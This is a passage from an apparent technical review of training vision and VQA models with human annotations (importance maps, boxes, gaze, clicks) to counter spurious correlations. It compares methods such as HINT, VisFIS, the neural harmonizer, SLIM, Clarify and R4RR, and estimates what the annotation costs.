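Human maps raised test accuracy by 8.1 points, but inverted maps raised it by 7.9 and random maps by 8.0. Drawing new random scores in every pass through the data made no difference either. The networks trained with human and random maps were both right or both wrong on about 91% of the questions, compared with 84% for the human-map network and the original model.

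The drop in training accuracy suggests that the extra loss weakened the link between question types and their usual answers, which is what Shrestha and colleagues conclude. A network that had learned to find the banana and identify its colour should do well on both training and test questions. These networks instead lost about 10 points on the training questions, and they also lost accuracy on VQAv2, where the usual answer is still a good guess. The drop is not conclusive by itself, because a model that stops using any spurious feature loses some accuracy wherever that feature still works. The results with random maps are much stronger evidence.

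To test their explanation, the researchers designed a penalty that uses no annotation at all. It trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, in addition to the ordinary loss. For an answer with a target score *t* and a predicted score *p*, the two terms together are

$$-t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p)-\log(1-p)$$

This sum is lowest at *p* = *t*/2, so the ideal score for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% test accuracy, about the same as either method with human guidance. Halving every score would not change the ranking of the answers, so the formula alone does not explain the gain. A poorer fit may make the model lose its language shortcuts, but this is still a hypothesis.

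The human maps had some effect on which regions the models used. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three most relevant ones. HINT and SCR did better on this measure with relevant regions than with irrelevant or random ones, but only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded.

Shrestha and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the training with irrelevant and random annotations as a control, to check whether the gain remains. They also ask researchers to report training accuracy alongside test accuracy, and to use datasets in which the relevant regions are known for every example.

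### Replies with other losses and other tests

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, applied the random-annotation control to a method that uses the marks in four ways. Let *e* be the human marks, $x_e$ the image with only the marked regions left, and $x_u$ the image with only the unmarked ones. Let $\tilde e$ be the model's own importance scores, based on input gradients, and $\tilde e_u$ the scores of the unmarked regions. The loss is

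$$\lambda_1\,\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda_2\,\ell(f(x_e),y)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(x_u)\big)-\lambda_4\cos(e,\tilde e)+\lambda_5\|\tilde e_u\|_1$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, and the third trains it to be uncertain when given only the unmarked ones. In the third term, *U* gives every answer the same probability, and KL measures the difference between two distributions. The last two terms are attribution penalties: one penalizes dissimilarity between the model's scores and the human marks, and the other pushes the scores of unmarked regions towards zero.

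The table gives accuracy on test questions with a changed mix of answers.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no annotation | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With random marks, VisFIS did worse than training on labels alone, so its gains depended on the content of the marks. VisFIS also raised accuracy on questions with the original mix of answers, from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI. One would expect this if the model had learned to use the image better, and it differs from the trade-off Shrestha and colleagues found.

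Some of the benefit of hiding regions came without annotation. On CLEVR-XAI, training on the marked regions alone raised accuracy by 4.1 points, while hiding regions at random raised it by 2.3. "Human knowledge" also describes most of the marks only loosely. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and the GQA marks come from the programs that generated the questions, combined with descriptions of the objects in each scene. Only the VQA-HAT maps directly record people's choices. Participants used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred photograph that they needed to answer a question. VisFIS's gain over training on labels alone was smallest on VQA-HAT, at about 2.4 points.

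Inaccurate marks may explain some of the weak results. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detected objects contained all the information needed for only 30% of their GQA training questions. A detector might, for example, have labelled a cow as a horse. The usual procedure marks any detected object that overlaps the right location enough. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also required the object's name and properties to be right.

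Reich and Schultz corrected the missing or wrong objects in the training data and repeated the comparison. Before the corrections, VisFIS raised accuracy from 55.9% to 57.6% on shifted test questions for which the detected objects contained all the necessary information. After the corrections, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, or to 66.4% if they matched the marks by location alone. A side effect of the loss alone would not explain why more accurate marks helped more. However, the same corrections brought no consistent benefit on the human maps of VQA-HAT. They point to sparse object descriptions and to questions that require common sense, for which the relevant objects are harder to define.

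In a later reply, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz argue that a test of grounding should make correct answers impossible without the relevant objects. Existing tests fall far short of this standard. On a shifted version of GQA, the model that Shrestha and colleagues used answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but about two-thirds of these correct answers did not depend properly on the relevant objects. Better use of the image may therefore fail to raise accuracy on such a test, and accuracy can rise for other reasons.

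Their new test, GQA-AUG, keeps the question but changes the object. If the answer was "cat", they replace the cat in the model's input with a dog, a bird or another animal and change the correct answer to match. A model that answers from the question alone gives the same answer every time. The same type of model scored 16.3% on these altered questions after ordinary training and 64.4% after training on corrected objects. Its accuracy on the original questions rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%.

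This weakens the broad conclusion that grounding is useless, since the test Shrestha and colleagues used could not measure grounding well. But the large gain came from correcting the input, and the experiment did not include an attribution penalty based on human maps. Their narrower finding, that the gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2 did not require relevant annotations, still stands.

### How far this applies to image classification

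The spurious feature in VQA-CPv2 is in the wording of the question, so no mark on the photograph can identify it. In Waterbirds it is in the photograph, and a mask around the bird excludes it. An image classifier also has no question from which to guess the answer. Human marks can therefore help more directly in classification, and the evidence supports this. Inverting the maps changed almost nothing in VQA, but when Rao and colleagues reversed the marks on Waterbirds-100, the network's predictions moved in the opposite direction.

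The control is still useful for classifiers, because Ghitu and colleagues suspected that weight penalties sometimes helped more than the masks, and comparing a guided network only with standard training cannot rule that out. The choice of control also matters. If most birds are near the centre of the photograph, a mask borrowed from another image will often cover part of the bird, so shuffled masks can keep some of the useful information. Comparing shuffled, inverted and average masks would help to separate the effect of knowledge about a particular image from that of the general rule "rely on the centre".

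### Human importance maps for ImageNet

The largest experiments with human importance maps use ClickMe, an online game by Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (*Learning what and where to attend*, 2018). A player saw an ImageNet photograph with its label and painted over the parts most informative for recognising the object. A neural network received only the painted parts. The round ended when the network classified the object correctly or after seven seconds, and faster recognition earned more points. In about eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. Players usually painted the faces of animals and parts such as wheels and cockpits.

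The researchers tested whether other people could recognize what was in an image from the marked parts alone. They flashed partly hidden photographs at 120 participants, who had just over half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. Participants reached their best accuracy when they could see the 6% of pixels that ClickMe ranked as most important. When the visible pixels were instead chosen using maps of where people tend to look when they have no task, participants needed the whole image to reach their best accuracy.

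Linsley and colleagues then trained a network with an attention module, a component that strengthens or weakens the network's response at each location. They penalised differences between the network's attention and the ClickMe maps, which were available for about 16% of the training images. The error rate on ImageNet fell from 27.3% to 26.2%. When they replaced each map with a box around the painted area, the error rate stayed at 27.2%, so the gain depended on the detail within the box. This is a useful control for coarse location, but it doesn't test random maps.

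The neural harmonizer, from Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, applies the ClickMe maps to input gradients and needs no attention module. Its loss is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\,z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\Big\|_2+\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here *g* is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to scale *i*, so the loss compares both fine detail and broad regions. *z* rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above the mean. The comparison therefore ignores the overall size of the gradients and focuses on the most important areas. Images without a human map contribute only to the other two terms.

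Fel and colleagues measured agreement as the rank correlation between a network's map and the human map, divided by the correlation between maps from two halves of the players (0.66). Among 84 existing networks, the highest agreement was 38%. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy (85.8%) reached only 22%. Only half of the networks matched the human maps better than a single average ClickMe map did, so a general preference for the centre can produce as much agreement as many networks reach.

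With the harmonizer, a vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy increased by 4%. Accuracy also improved for two of the other three networks, and very slightly for the third. The harmonized transformer's decisions became more like people's in a separate task, detecting animals in partly hidden images. This result is stronger evidence than the agreement score, because the loss did not train the network to match human decisions.

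These experiments show that training with human maps can be associated with higher accuracy on a large dataset. But they compared these networks with networks trained without maps, so they do not show how much of the gain random maps would have produced. An independent evaluation, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), found that harmonized models were on average only slightly more human-like on two other datasets.

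Much of the same team later tested robustness to adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that makes a model change its answer. In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues report that fooling a harmonized ResNet-50 took an average change of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for a network trained specifically to resist attacks, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. Successful attacks on harmonized networks tended to alter the parts of the image that people consider important, such as a monkey's face.

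However, resisting deliberate pixel changes is different from coping with a new background or hospital. It also does not guarantee human-like judgement. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 highly robust ImageNet models, which agreed with people on 61% to 73% of images, below the ceiling of 86% to 88% set by agreement among people. Another kind of human data provides some evidence on distribution shift. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that training models to match human judgements of similarity improved results on several altered versions of ImageNet, but those judgements do not mark any part of an image as relevant.

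### Whether people mark the right features

Even if a model learns exactly what people mark, the marks may be incomplete or wrong. People mark the same image differently, with an average correlation of 0.58 between two ClickMe players' maps, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images. Radiologists vary to a similar degree in how they inspect an X-ray. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read the same 41 chest X-rays while a device tracked their eyes. They all spent most time on the lungs and heart, but the correlation between their gaze paths was only 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Averaging several people's marks reduces individual noise but keeps any error they share.

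People may share the error of leaving out useful context. Fel and colleagues found that people selected less context than networks did and concentrated on parts of the object. They also found that, beyond a certain point, more accurate networks matched people's selections less closely. They think these networks may have used either valid evidence that people overlook or shortcuts in ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy cannot show which explanation is right, because the same shortcuts can work on its test images.

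Deleting parts of an image measures more directly how much a classifier uses what lies outside people's marks. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) compared masks from human annotators with random masks of the same size, which covered 28% of the image. Deleting the human-marked area affected a classifier five to six times as much as deleting a random area, so the annotators had found regions that mattered to it. But some larger masks that matched the human ones less well had an even greater effect, which means the classifier also used pixels outside the marked area. The test cannot show whether those pixels held useful context or a spurious feature.

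People can also mark the right place and still include a shortcut. In GQA, for example, matching by location marked many irrelevant objects in nearly the same place as the relevant ones. An exact outline would exclude most of these, but it would not help when the spurious feature changes the relevant pixels themselves, as the direction of the beam does in a chest X-ray.

The hardest case is an expert who cannot say what knowledge they use. Mehta (2026), in *RadAI*, describes radiologists' search strategies as "largely implicit". The published version of *Seeing through experts' eyes* treats gaze patterns shared by radiologists as a sign of unstated knowledge they rely on. Eye tracking could capture such knowledge without asking radiologists to explain it. But people also look at places to rule them out, and *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*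 (2025) acknowledges that eye-tracking data do not reveal intention directly.

*From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) measures how well gaze indicates the location of individual findings. It uses 987 findings from readings in which radiologists dictated a report while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The table gives the share of findings for which the peak of each method's map fell inside the region annotated for that finding.

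| Source of the map | Peak inside the region |
|---|---|
| All gaze during the reading | 40.6% |
| Average location of the finding in other patients, no gaze | 50.4% |
| Gaze from shortly before and during the sentence about the finding | 62.1% |
| Gaze, timing, average location and words such as "left" | 79.2% |
| Learned weighting of the gaze points | 82.5% |

Raw gaze was a worse guide than an average map that used no gaze, but gaze became useful once the researchers linked it to what the radiologist was saying. They also ran a control similar to the random-annotation control, replacing each gaze record with records from other patients who had the same finding in a similarly described place. This lowered the learned method's accuracy by 28 points, so the individual records contained information beyond the finding and its described location. However, Lee and colleagues compared gaze with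 regions that annotators had marked deliberately, which cannot show whether gaze also captures evidence that experts are unable to point out.

Training a classifier with gaze tests the value of gaze more directly, but the results depend heavily on the training settings. In *FixationFormer*, Beckmann and Risse (2026) reran an earlier gaze-based classifier under their own training procedure, and its accuracy on one set of chest X-rays was 71.0% instead of the published 83.2%. Their own model reached 84.1%. The model takes gaze as an input along with the image, so a radiologist has to read every new X-ray before it can be classified.

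## What annotation costs and how far it can be cut

If annotations help because of what people know, people have to be paid to make them. The cost depends partly on the kind of mark, since an annotator needs about two seconds to click on a bird and over a minute to outline it. It also depends on how many images need a mark, who can make it, and how much checking and tuning the marks require.

### Measured times

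Pixel masks take the longest to draw. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) puts the time to outline one object at 79 seconds, based on a report of 22 worker hours for 1,000 outlines in the COCO collection, and also cites an estimate of 54 seconds. In the paper's own tests on PASCAL VOC photographs, crowdworkers took a median of 2.4 seconds to click on the first object of a class and 0.9 seconds for each further one. Drawing a squiggle on an object took 10.9 seconds. These two quicker marks show where the object is but not how far it extends.

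Annotators usually draw a bounding box by dragging a rectangle between opposite corners. This is slow because the corners mostly lie off the object, so people have to adjust the sides afterwards. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead. This took 7.0 seconds per box, compared with 34.5 seconds for the usual method (25.5 to draw the box and 9.0 to check it) in earlier work with other annotators. The boxes were equally accurate. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), where annotators drew 90% of the boxes with the four clicks, reports an average of 7.4 seconds.

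In *SLIM*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024) timed group labels and yes-or-no judgements on 120 Waterbirds images, with 60 crowdworkers for each task. Workers took an average of 4.9 seconds to give a group label by naming the background, and 4.5 seconds to judge whether the region highlighted by an attribution map showed the bird. On NICO, a set of animal photographs with eight kinds of setting, the times were 7.9 and 5.3 seconds. A group label on Waterbirds takes about 70% as long as drawing a box, but it doesn't show where anything is in the image.

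A single written description covers a whole dataset. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports that people without machine-learning expertise took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset to describe what a classifier was getting wrong. Writing a description of each class for a vision-language model should also take minutes.

Eye tracking has no comparable price per image. If a radiologist would read the X-ray anyway, recording their gaze adds little time, but otherwise the cost includes the radiologist's time for the whole reading. Eye tracking also requires equipment that *Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) calls "costly and intrusive".

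These times come mostly from everyday photographs and can be far too low for harder images. *Let Human Sketches Help* (2025) reports that outlining a camouflaged object takes about 60 minutes, although drawing a box around it takes about 3 seconds.

### A budget for Waterbirds

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images with one bird each. At 79 seconds per bird, outlining them all takes 105.2 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues paid $0.15 for ten images at about 7 seconds each, or roughly $7.70 an hour. At that rate, the outlines would cost about $810. The table repeats the calculation for the other kinds of annotation.

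| Annotation | Seconds per image | Total seconds | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | 79 | 378,805 | 105.2 | $810 |
| Box, usual method | 34.5 | 165,428 | 46.0 | $354 |
| Squiggle | 10.9 | 52,266 | 14.5 | $112 |
| Box, four clicks | 7.0 | 33,565 | 9.3 | $72 |
| Group label | 4.9 | 23,496 | 6.5 | $50 |
| Yes-or-no judgement | 4.5 | 21,578 | 6.0 | $46 |
| Single click | 2.4 | 11,508 | 3.2 | $25 |
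| Description of the errors | – | 162 | 0.045 | $0.35 |

A higher wage raises every amount in proportion. Real bills also include overheads. Papadopoulos and colleagues annotated 5,011 PASCAL VOC images in 14.3 hours. That time would cost $110 at the same wage, but they paid $147. Part of the difference arose because each batch of ten included one image with a known answer, and the crowdsourcing platform's commission may explain the rest. At their price of about two cents a box, boxes for Waterbirds would cost $96.

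Marking fewer images saves more time than switching to a quicker kind of mark. Replacing outlines with four-click boxes cuts the time by a factor of 11, while marking only 1% of the images cuts it by a factor of 100. Rao and colleagues changed a network's predictions on Waterbirds-100 with about 48 boxes, which would take less than six minutes to draw.

### Costs outside the table

Checking adds to annotation time for every kind of mark. Bearman and colleagues included 10 images with known answers in every task of 50 and required at least 8 correct clicks. Workers therefore annotated 50 images for every 40 new ones, which adds 25% to the time. Even with this check, 7.2% of the clicks landed on a pixel of the wrong class.

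Testing crowdworkers before they start can be better value than hiding check images in their work. In a trial on 200 images, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared crowdworkers' boxes with the reference boxes. The average overlap was 75.4% without any checks, 85.7% when workers first had to pass a short test, and only slightly higher, at 87.1%, when hidden check images were used as well. Workers take the test only until they pass, but every batch has to include check images.

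Another safeguard is to ask several people the same question. In *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022), two or three annotators answered each yes-or-no question about a point in an image, and a question stayed unresolved if they disagreed. Group labels may need multiple annotators more than judgements about attribution maps. In the Waterbirds timing study, on average, 81.9% of workers chose the most common group label for an image, while 94.6% agreed on whether the highlighted region was right. On NICO the figures were 70.1% and 95.1%, but workers there chose among many settings for the group label and only two answers for the map. Collecting three group labels for each Waterbirds image would take 19.6 hours in total, about twice as long as one round of boxes.

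Finding the spurious feature is a separate cost. Group labels require it, but a mask around the bird does not.

Tuning can take more resources than annotating the images. Choosing the strength of an attribution penalty by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on validation images. Labeling the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds takes 1.6 hours at 4.9 seconds each. Each setting also has to be trained separately, so the search that Idrissi and colleagues used, with 50 settings and five runs of each, takes 250 runs per method. For a method that trains 7 times as slowly, such as perturbation training with a gradient penalty, the search takes as long as 1,750 ordinary runs.

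### When only an expert can mark the image

Crowdworkers can recognise a bird, but marking the signs of a disease takes a specialist. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews studies that timed such work. In one, a physician took 421 seconds to outline a heart in a CT scan by hand and 122 seconds to correct a model's outline. At those rates, 4,795 scans would take 561 hours (about 14 working weeks) by hand, or 162 hours (about 4 weeks) by correcting a model's outlines. CT scans are three-dimensional, so a flat X-ray should take less time.

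The 122 seconds is also a favourable figure, because it is the average for the last ten of 933 hearts, after the model had learned from the physician's earlier corrections. Sporring warns against treating savings late in a project as savings over the whole project. In another study, correcting a model's outlines saved up to 90.3% of the time for kidneys and up to 48.2% for tumours. The estimated saving per tumour examination was $5.63, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09. One person did each timed task, so the interval doesn't reflect differences between experts.

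With experts, choosing fewer images matters much more. Outlining 1% of the scans by hand would take 5.6 hours.

### SLIM: a few images chosen well

Xuan and colleagues' method, SLIM, asks people about a small sample and extends their answers to similar images. It has four steps:

1. A network trains in the standard way. For each image, the program multiplies the network's features by its Grad-CAM map and reduces the result to two dimensions, so that images with similar content and similar attribution lie close together.
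2. The program groups these points into clusters and picks the image nearest the centre of each. People judge whether the highlighted region of that image is correct, and an algorithm spreads their answers to neighbouring images.
3. The program discards images whose attribution is probably wrong. It splits the features of the others into a core part, where attribution is high, and an environment part, where it is low. It then clusters each part and draws a subset that balances their combinations.
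4. A new network trains on this subset with the ordinary loss.

The program draws more images from more varied clusters. If $\bar d_i$ is the average distance of the images in core cluster *i* from its centre, and *N* is the size of the subset, the cluster contributes

$$n_i=N\,\frac{\bar d_i}{\sum_j \bar d_j}$$

images. With *N* = 480 and average distances of 2 and 3, for example, two clusters contribute 192 and 288 images. The same rule divides each share among the environment clusters.

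On Waterbirds, people judged 120 images, or 2.5% of the training set. At 4.5 seconds each, this takes nine minutes and costs $1.16. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 62.6% for standard training and 89.9% for group DRO, which used a group label on every training image. On CelebA, 200 judgements raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 89.4%. On the ISIC skin photographs, 120 expert judgements raised it from 56.7% to 79.1%.

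Nearly all of the saving comes from the small sample, since a yes-or-no judgement is only slightly quicker than a group label. But the sample can be too small. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 78.2% with 60 judgements, while increasing the number of judgements from 120 to 180 made almost no difference.

The 120 judgements also exclude the annotation needed to choose the size of the subset. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% when the subset held 10% of the training images, but 82.4% at 5% and 82.3% at 12%. A developer who wants to find the best size by worst-group accuracy needs images with group labels.

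SLIM collects less detail about location, because a "no" doesn't show where the right feature is. It can respond to a spurious feature nobody has named if that feature appears in the attribution map. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that SLIM misses features such as colour and lighting, which occupy no separate region. Like other balancing methods, it needs some images that break the spurious link.

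### Clarify: correcting a model in a sentence

With Clarify, a person describes the model's mistakes instead of judging individual images. A web page shows validation images of one class, with the model's correct classifications on one side and its errors on the other. The user completes a sentence that begins "The AI is often wrong on images that have". For a bird classifier, the answer might be "forest".

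CLIP then measures how similar each image is to the phrase, and a threshold separates images that match it from those that don't. The page shows an error score, 2(*A* − 0.5), where *A* is the accuracy of predicting the model's errors from this split, with errors and correct answers weighted equally. An accuracy of 80% gives a score of 0.6, and an accuracy of 50%, which is chance, gives 0. Users can try other phrases until the score improves.

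For retraining, the program uses the phrase and the threshold to split the training images of that class into $D_>$ and $D_\le$. It keeps a pretrained CLIP network fixed and fits a new last layer by minimising

$$\max\big(L(D_>),\,L(D_\le)\big)$$

where *L* is the average loss on a subset. This resembles group DRO, except that a phrase defines the groups. It adds no settings to tune beyond those of the original training.

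Lee and colleagues tested this with 26 people who had some programming experience but were not required to know machine learning. The table shows results for a CLIP version of ResNet-50.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard training, balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
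| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO with group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The average participant's phrase raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 6 points but lowered average accuracy by 12. The gain on CelebA was much larger, although balancing the classes alone achieved a good part of it. These results are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues used the phrase from each participant that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Picking that phrase requires group labels, and labelling the Waterbirds validation set would take far longer than writing the phrases.

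Clarify can also reveal spurious features that nobody has named. Some participants noticed that the CelebA model often misclassified people with dark blond or bleached hair. Lee and colleagues then used the interface themselves on ImageNet and described 31 weaknesses. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed them on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 difficult subsets from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

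They compared their phrases with keywords from an automatic method, which proposed words such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. Retraining with those keywords lowered accuracy on the subsets they defined, from 45.2% to 44.3%, so human judgement was useful here.

Describing a failure in a sentence leaves out location and fine detail. It works only if the failure is easy to put into words and CLIP can recognise what the words describe, which Lee and colleagues consider a limitation for medical images. Some participants wrote phrases that were too general or noticed only large, obvious objects. The validation images must also contain the model's errors, so the method is of little use when every bird appears against the background that matches it.

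### Traces that annotators leave anyway

People who label images already point at them. To build ImageNet, workers looked at a grid of photographs and clicked on those that showed a given class, but the dataset's makers kept only the labels. Han and colleagues repeated this for the 1.28 million training images and recorded the clicks and mouse paths. COCO workers drag an icon for each class onto the photograph, and Han and colleagues recorded where the icon landed.

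These marks are fairly accurate, even though nobody asked the workers to locate anything precisely. On ImageNet, 82.9% of the clicks fell inside the object's box, and on COCO, 92.3% of the icons landed on the object itself. But with one worker per image, the COCO workers found only 61.9% of the classes present.

Han and colleagues trained networks to predict the click position *z* as well as the label *y*:

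$$\ell\big(g(f(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|h(f(x))-z\big\|$$

Here *f* produces the features, *g* predicts the label from them and *h* predicts the position. The distance is a smoothed version of the absolute difference. Control networks were trained to predict random points instead. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on a test that swaps backgrounds to measure reliance on them. ViT-Ti and ViT-S are small vision transformers.

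| Network | Labels only | Random points | Recorded clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| ViT-Ti | 12.1 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-S | 10.5 | 10.5 | 8.7 |

Random points produced more than half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and nearly all of it for ViT-Ti. On this test, only ViT-S clearly benefited from the information in the clicks. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for ResNet-50 and 0.9 points for ViT-B, a larger transformer.

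The traces are free only if someone records them during the original labelling. Han and colleagues spent $24,000 repeating the ImageNet process with one worker per image, and $10,000 on COCO. The ImageNet figure is about 1.9 cents per training image, partly because workers also looked through three new photographs for each original one. At that price, clicks for Waterbirds would cost $90, about as much as boxes. Clicks also don't record the object's extent, and a worker who clicks on a duck has not judged which parts of it matter. Mouse paths may contain private information, so Han and colleagues recommend asking annotators for consent.

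### Turning a click or a box into a mask

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines an object when a user clicks on it or draws a box around it. For *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025), annotators drew each box in 12 to 15 seconds, and SAM turned the boxes into masks in 0.56 seconds per image. Outlining an object by hand could take over two minutes. On Waterbirds, drawing boxes with four clicks each would take 9.3 hours of human work, and SAM would need about 45 minutes of computing to produce the masks. Outlining by hand would take 105 hours.

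Recent papers report similar savings. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) estimates that its method needs 300 annotator-hours of labelling, mostly for boxes, compared with 4,311 for a model trained on outlines. Its method was also more accurate. The estimate excludes 108 masks used to choose settings. In a test with 30 crowdworkers, *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) found that choosing from ready-made SAM masks was faster and more accurate than drawing outlines.

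Later versions of SAM reduce the human work further. *SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotation time fell from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds per frame with a model that carries an outline from one video frame to the next, but this method doesn't help with unrelated photographs. *SAM 3* (2025) introduced a model that finds every object matching a phrase, so one phrase could replace thousands of clicks. *Mask to Concept* (2026) uses this model to label the rest of a medical dataset from a few example masks, although the test used existing masks in place of human work.

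Someone still has to check the masks. To build the training data for SAM 3, people accepted or rejected proposed masks, looked for missing objects and added them with clicks. Sporring cites a study in which annotators took about four seconds to decide that a mask needed no correction. At that speed, checking all the Waterbirds masks would take 5.3 hours, longer than the 3.2 hours needed to click on every bird.

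Skipping the check leaves errors in the labels. For *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of emergency medical videos, a model drew the boxes and SAM 2 turned them into masks. This cut the time needed to label boxes from an estimated 66 hours to one, but the boxes' average overlap with human-drawn ones was only 0.76, and any error in a box could carry over to its mask.

A segmentation model outlines an object but doesn't determine whether that object is the one that matters. The outline's extra precision may also add little when the penalty tolerates loose boxes, as the Energy loss does.

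## How the remedies compare on the same data

Whether annotation is worth its price depends on what a developer could achieve without it or with a cheaper kind. Most papers compare a new method with standard training and the most similar methods. Few compare human guidance, balancing and altered images with one another, and the rankings in those that do depend heavily on the test setup.

### What a fair comparison needs

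A fair comparison gives every method the same network, training images, amount of human effort, and information for choosing settings. It also includes a count of the counterexamples in the training set, which are images where the spurious feature does not match the label. Published comparisons often violate one of these conditions.

A remedy has more room to improve a network that starts out weak. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) used a method called CRAYON to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 28.4% to 76.0%. On a training set with the same group sizes, Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, obtained 71.2% with standard training alone. Idrissi and colleagues carefully tuned standard training and obtained 85.5%, which is higher than CRAYON's result despite its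 48-point gain.

Simple annotations can also take more time in total than detailed ones. CRAYON needs only yes-or-no answers, but Lee and colleagues showed each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images to two people. At 4.5 seconds per answer, the time that Xuan and colleagues measured for a similar question, answering for every image would take 12.0 hours. Drawing a four-click box around every bird would take 9.3 hours.

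Validation images matter just as much. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately kept only two validation images from each minority group in most of their tests. With four groups weighted equally, one such image moves the average by 12.5 points, so luck plays a large part in choosing settings. By contrast, Yang tuned on hundreds of counterexamples even when the training set had none. Rao and colleagues, who used no counterexamples, reached 56.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds-100 with a guided ResNet-50, while Yang reached 84.8% with the same type of network. The methods also differ in other ways, including the number of images with guidance, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the validation set.

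### The same methods with and without counterexamples

Yang's results show how counterexamples can reverse a ranking. The guidance method, R4RR ("Right for the Right Regions"), starts from phrases that name the object and its usual surroundings. A program built on CLIP turns them into a map for each training image. The network first learns from the labels alone, and training then adds a penalty on the difference between this map and the network's own:

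$$\lambda\sum_p T_p\log\frac{T_p}{S_p}$$

Here $T_p$ and $S_p$ are the shares of the program's map and the network's map at position *p*. The main competing balancing method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), refits only the last layer and gives extra weight to images the first network predicted poorly. It needs no group labels in training. The table gives averages over five runs, and the average accuracy weights the four groups equally.

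| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds-100, worst group | Waterbirds-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.2% | 87.1% | 40.3% | 70.2% |
| Reweighting by class | 70.8% | 86.7% | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| GALS | 76.0% | 89.1% | 57.2% | 79.9% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 91.9% | 38.4% | 69.6% |
| R4RR | 87.1% | 90.2% | 84.8% | 89.1% |

With 240 counterexamples in training, AFR led by 3 points. Without any, AFR did slightly worse than standard training, while R4RR lost only 2 points. AFR's lead on ordinary Waterbirds is also less certain than it looks, because Yang chose AFR's settings by worst-group accuracy but R4RR's by average accuracy over the groups, which favours AFR on worst-group accuracy.

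R4RR's training procedure contributed more to its accuracy than the quality of its maps did. On Waterbirds-100, R4RR's maps with GALS's gradient penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.9%, while GALS's maps with R4RR's procedure gave 76.2%. Applying both losses from the start, instead of learning the labels first, lowered R4RR's score from 84.8% to 63.4%.

### CRAYON: yes or no

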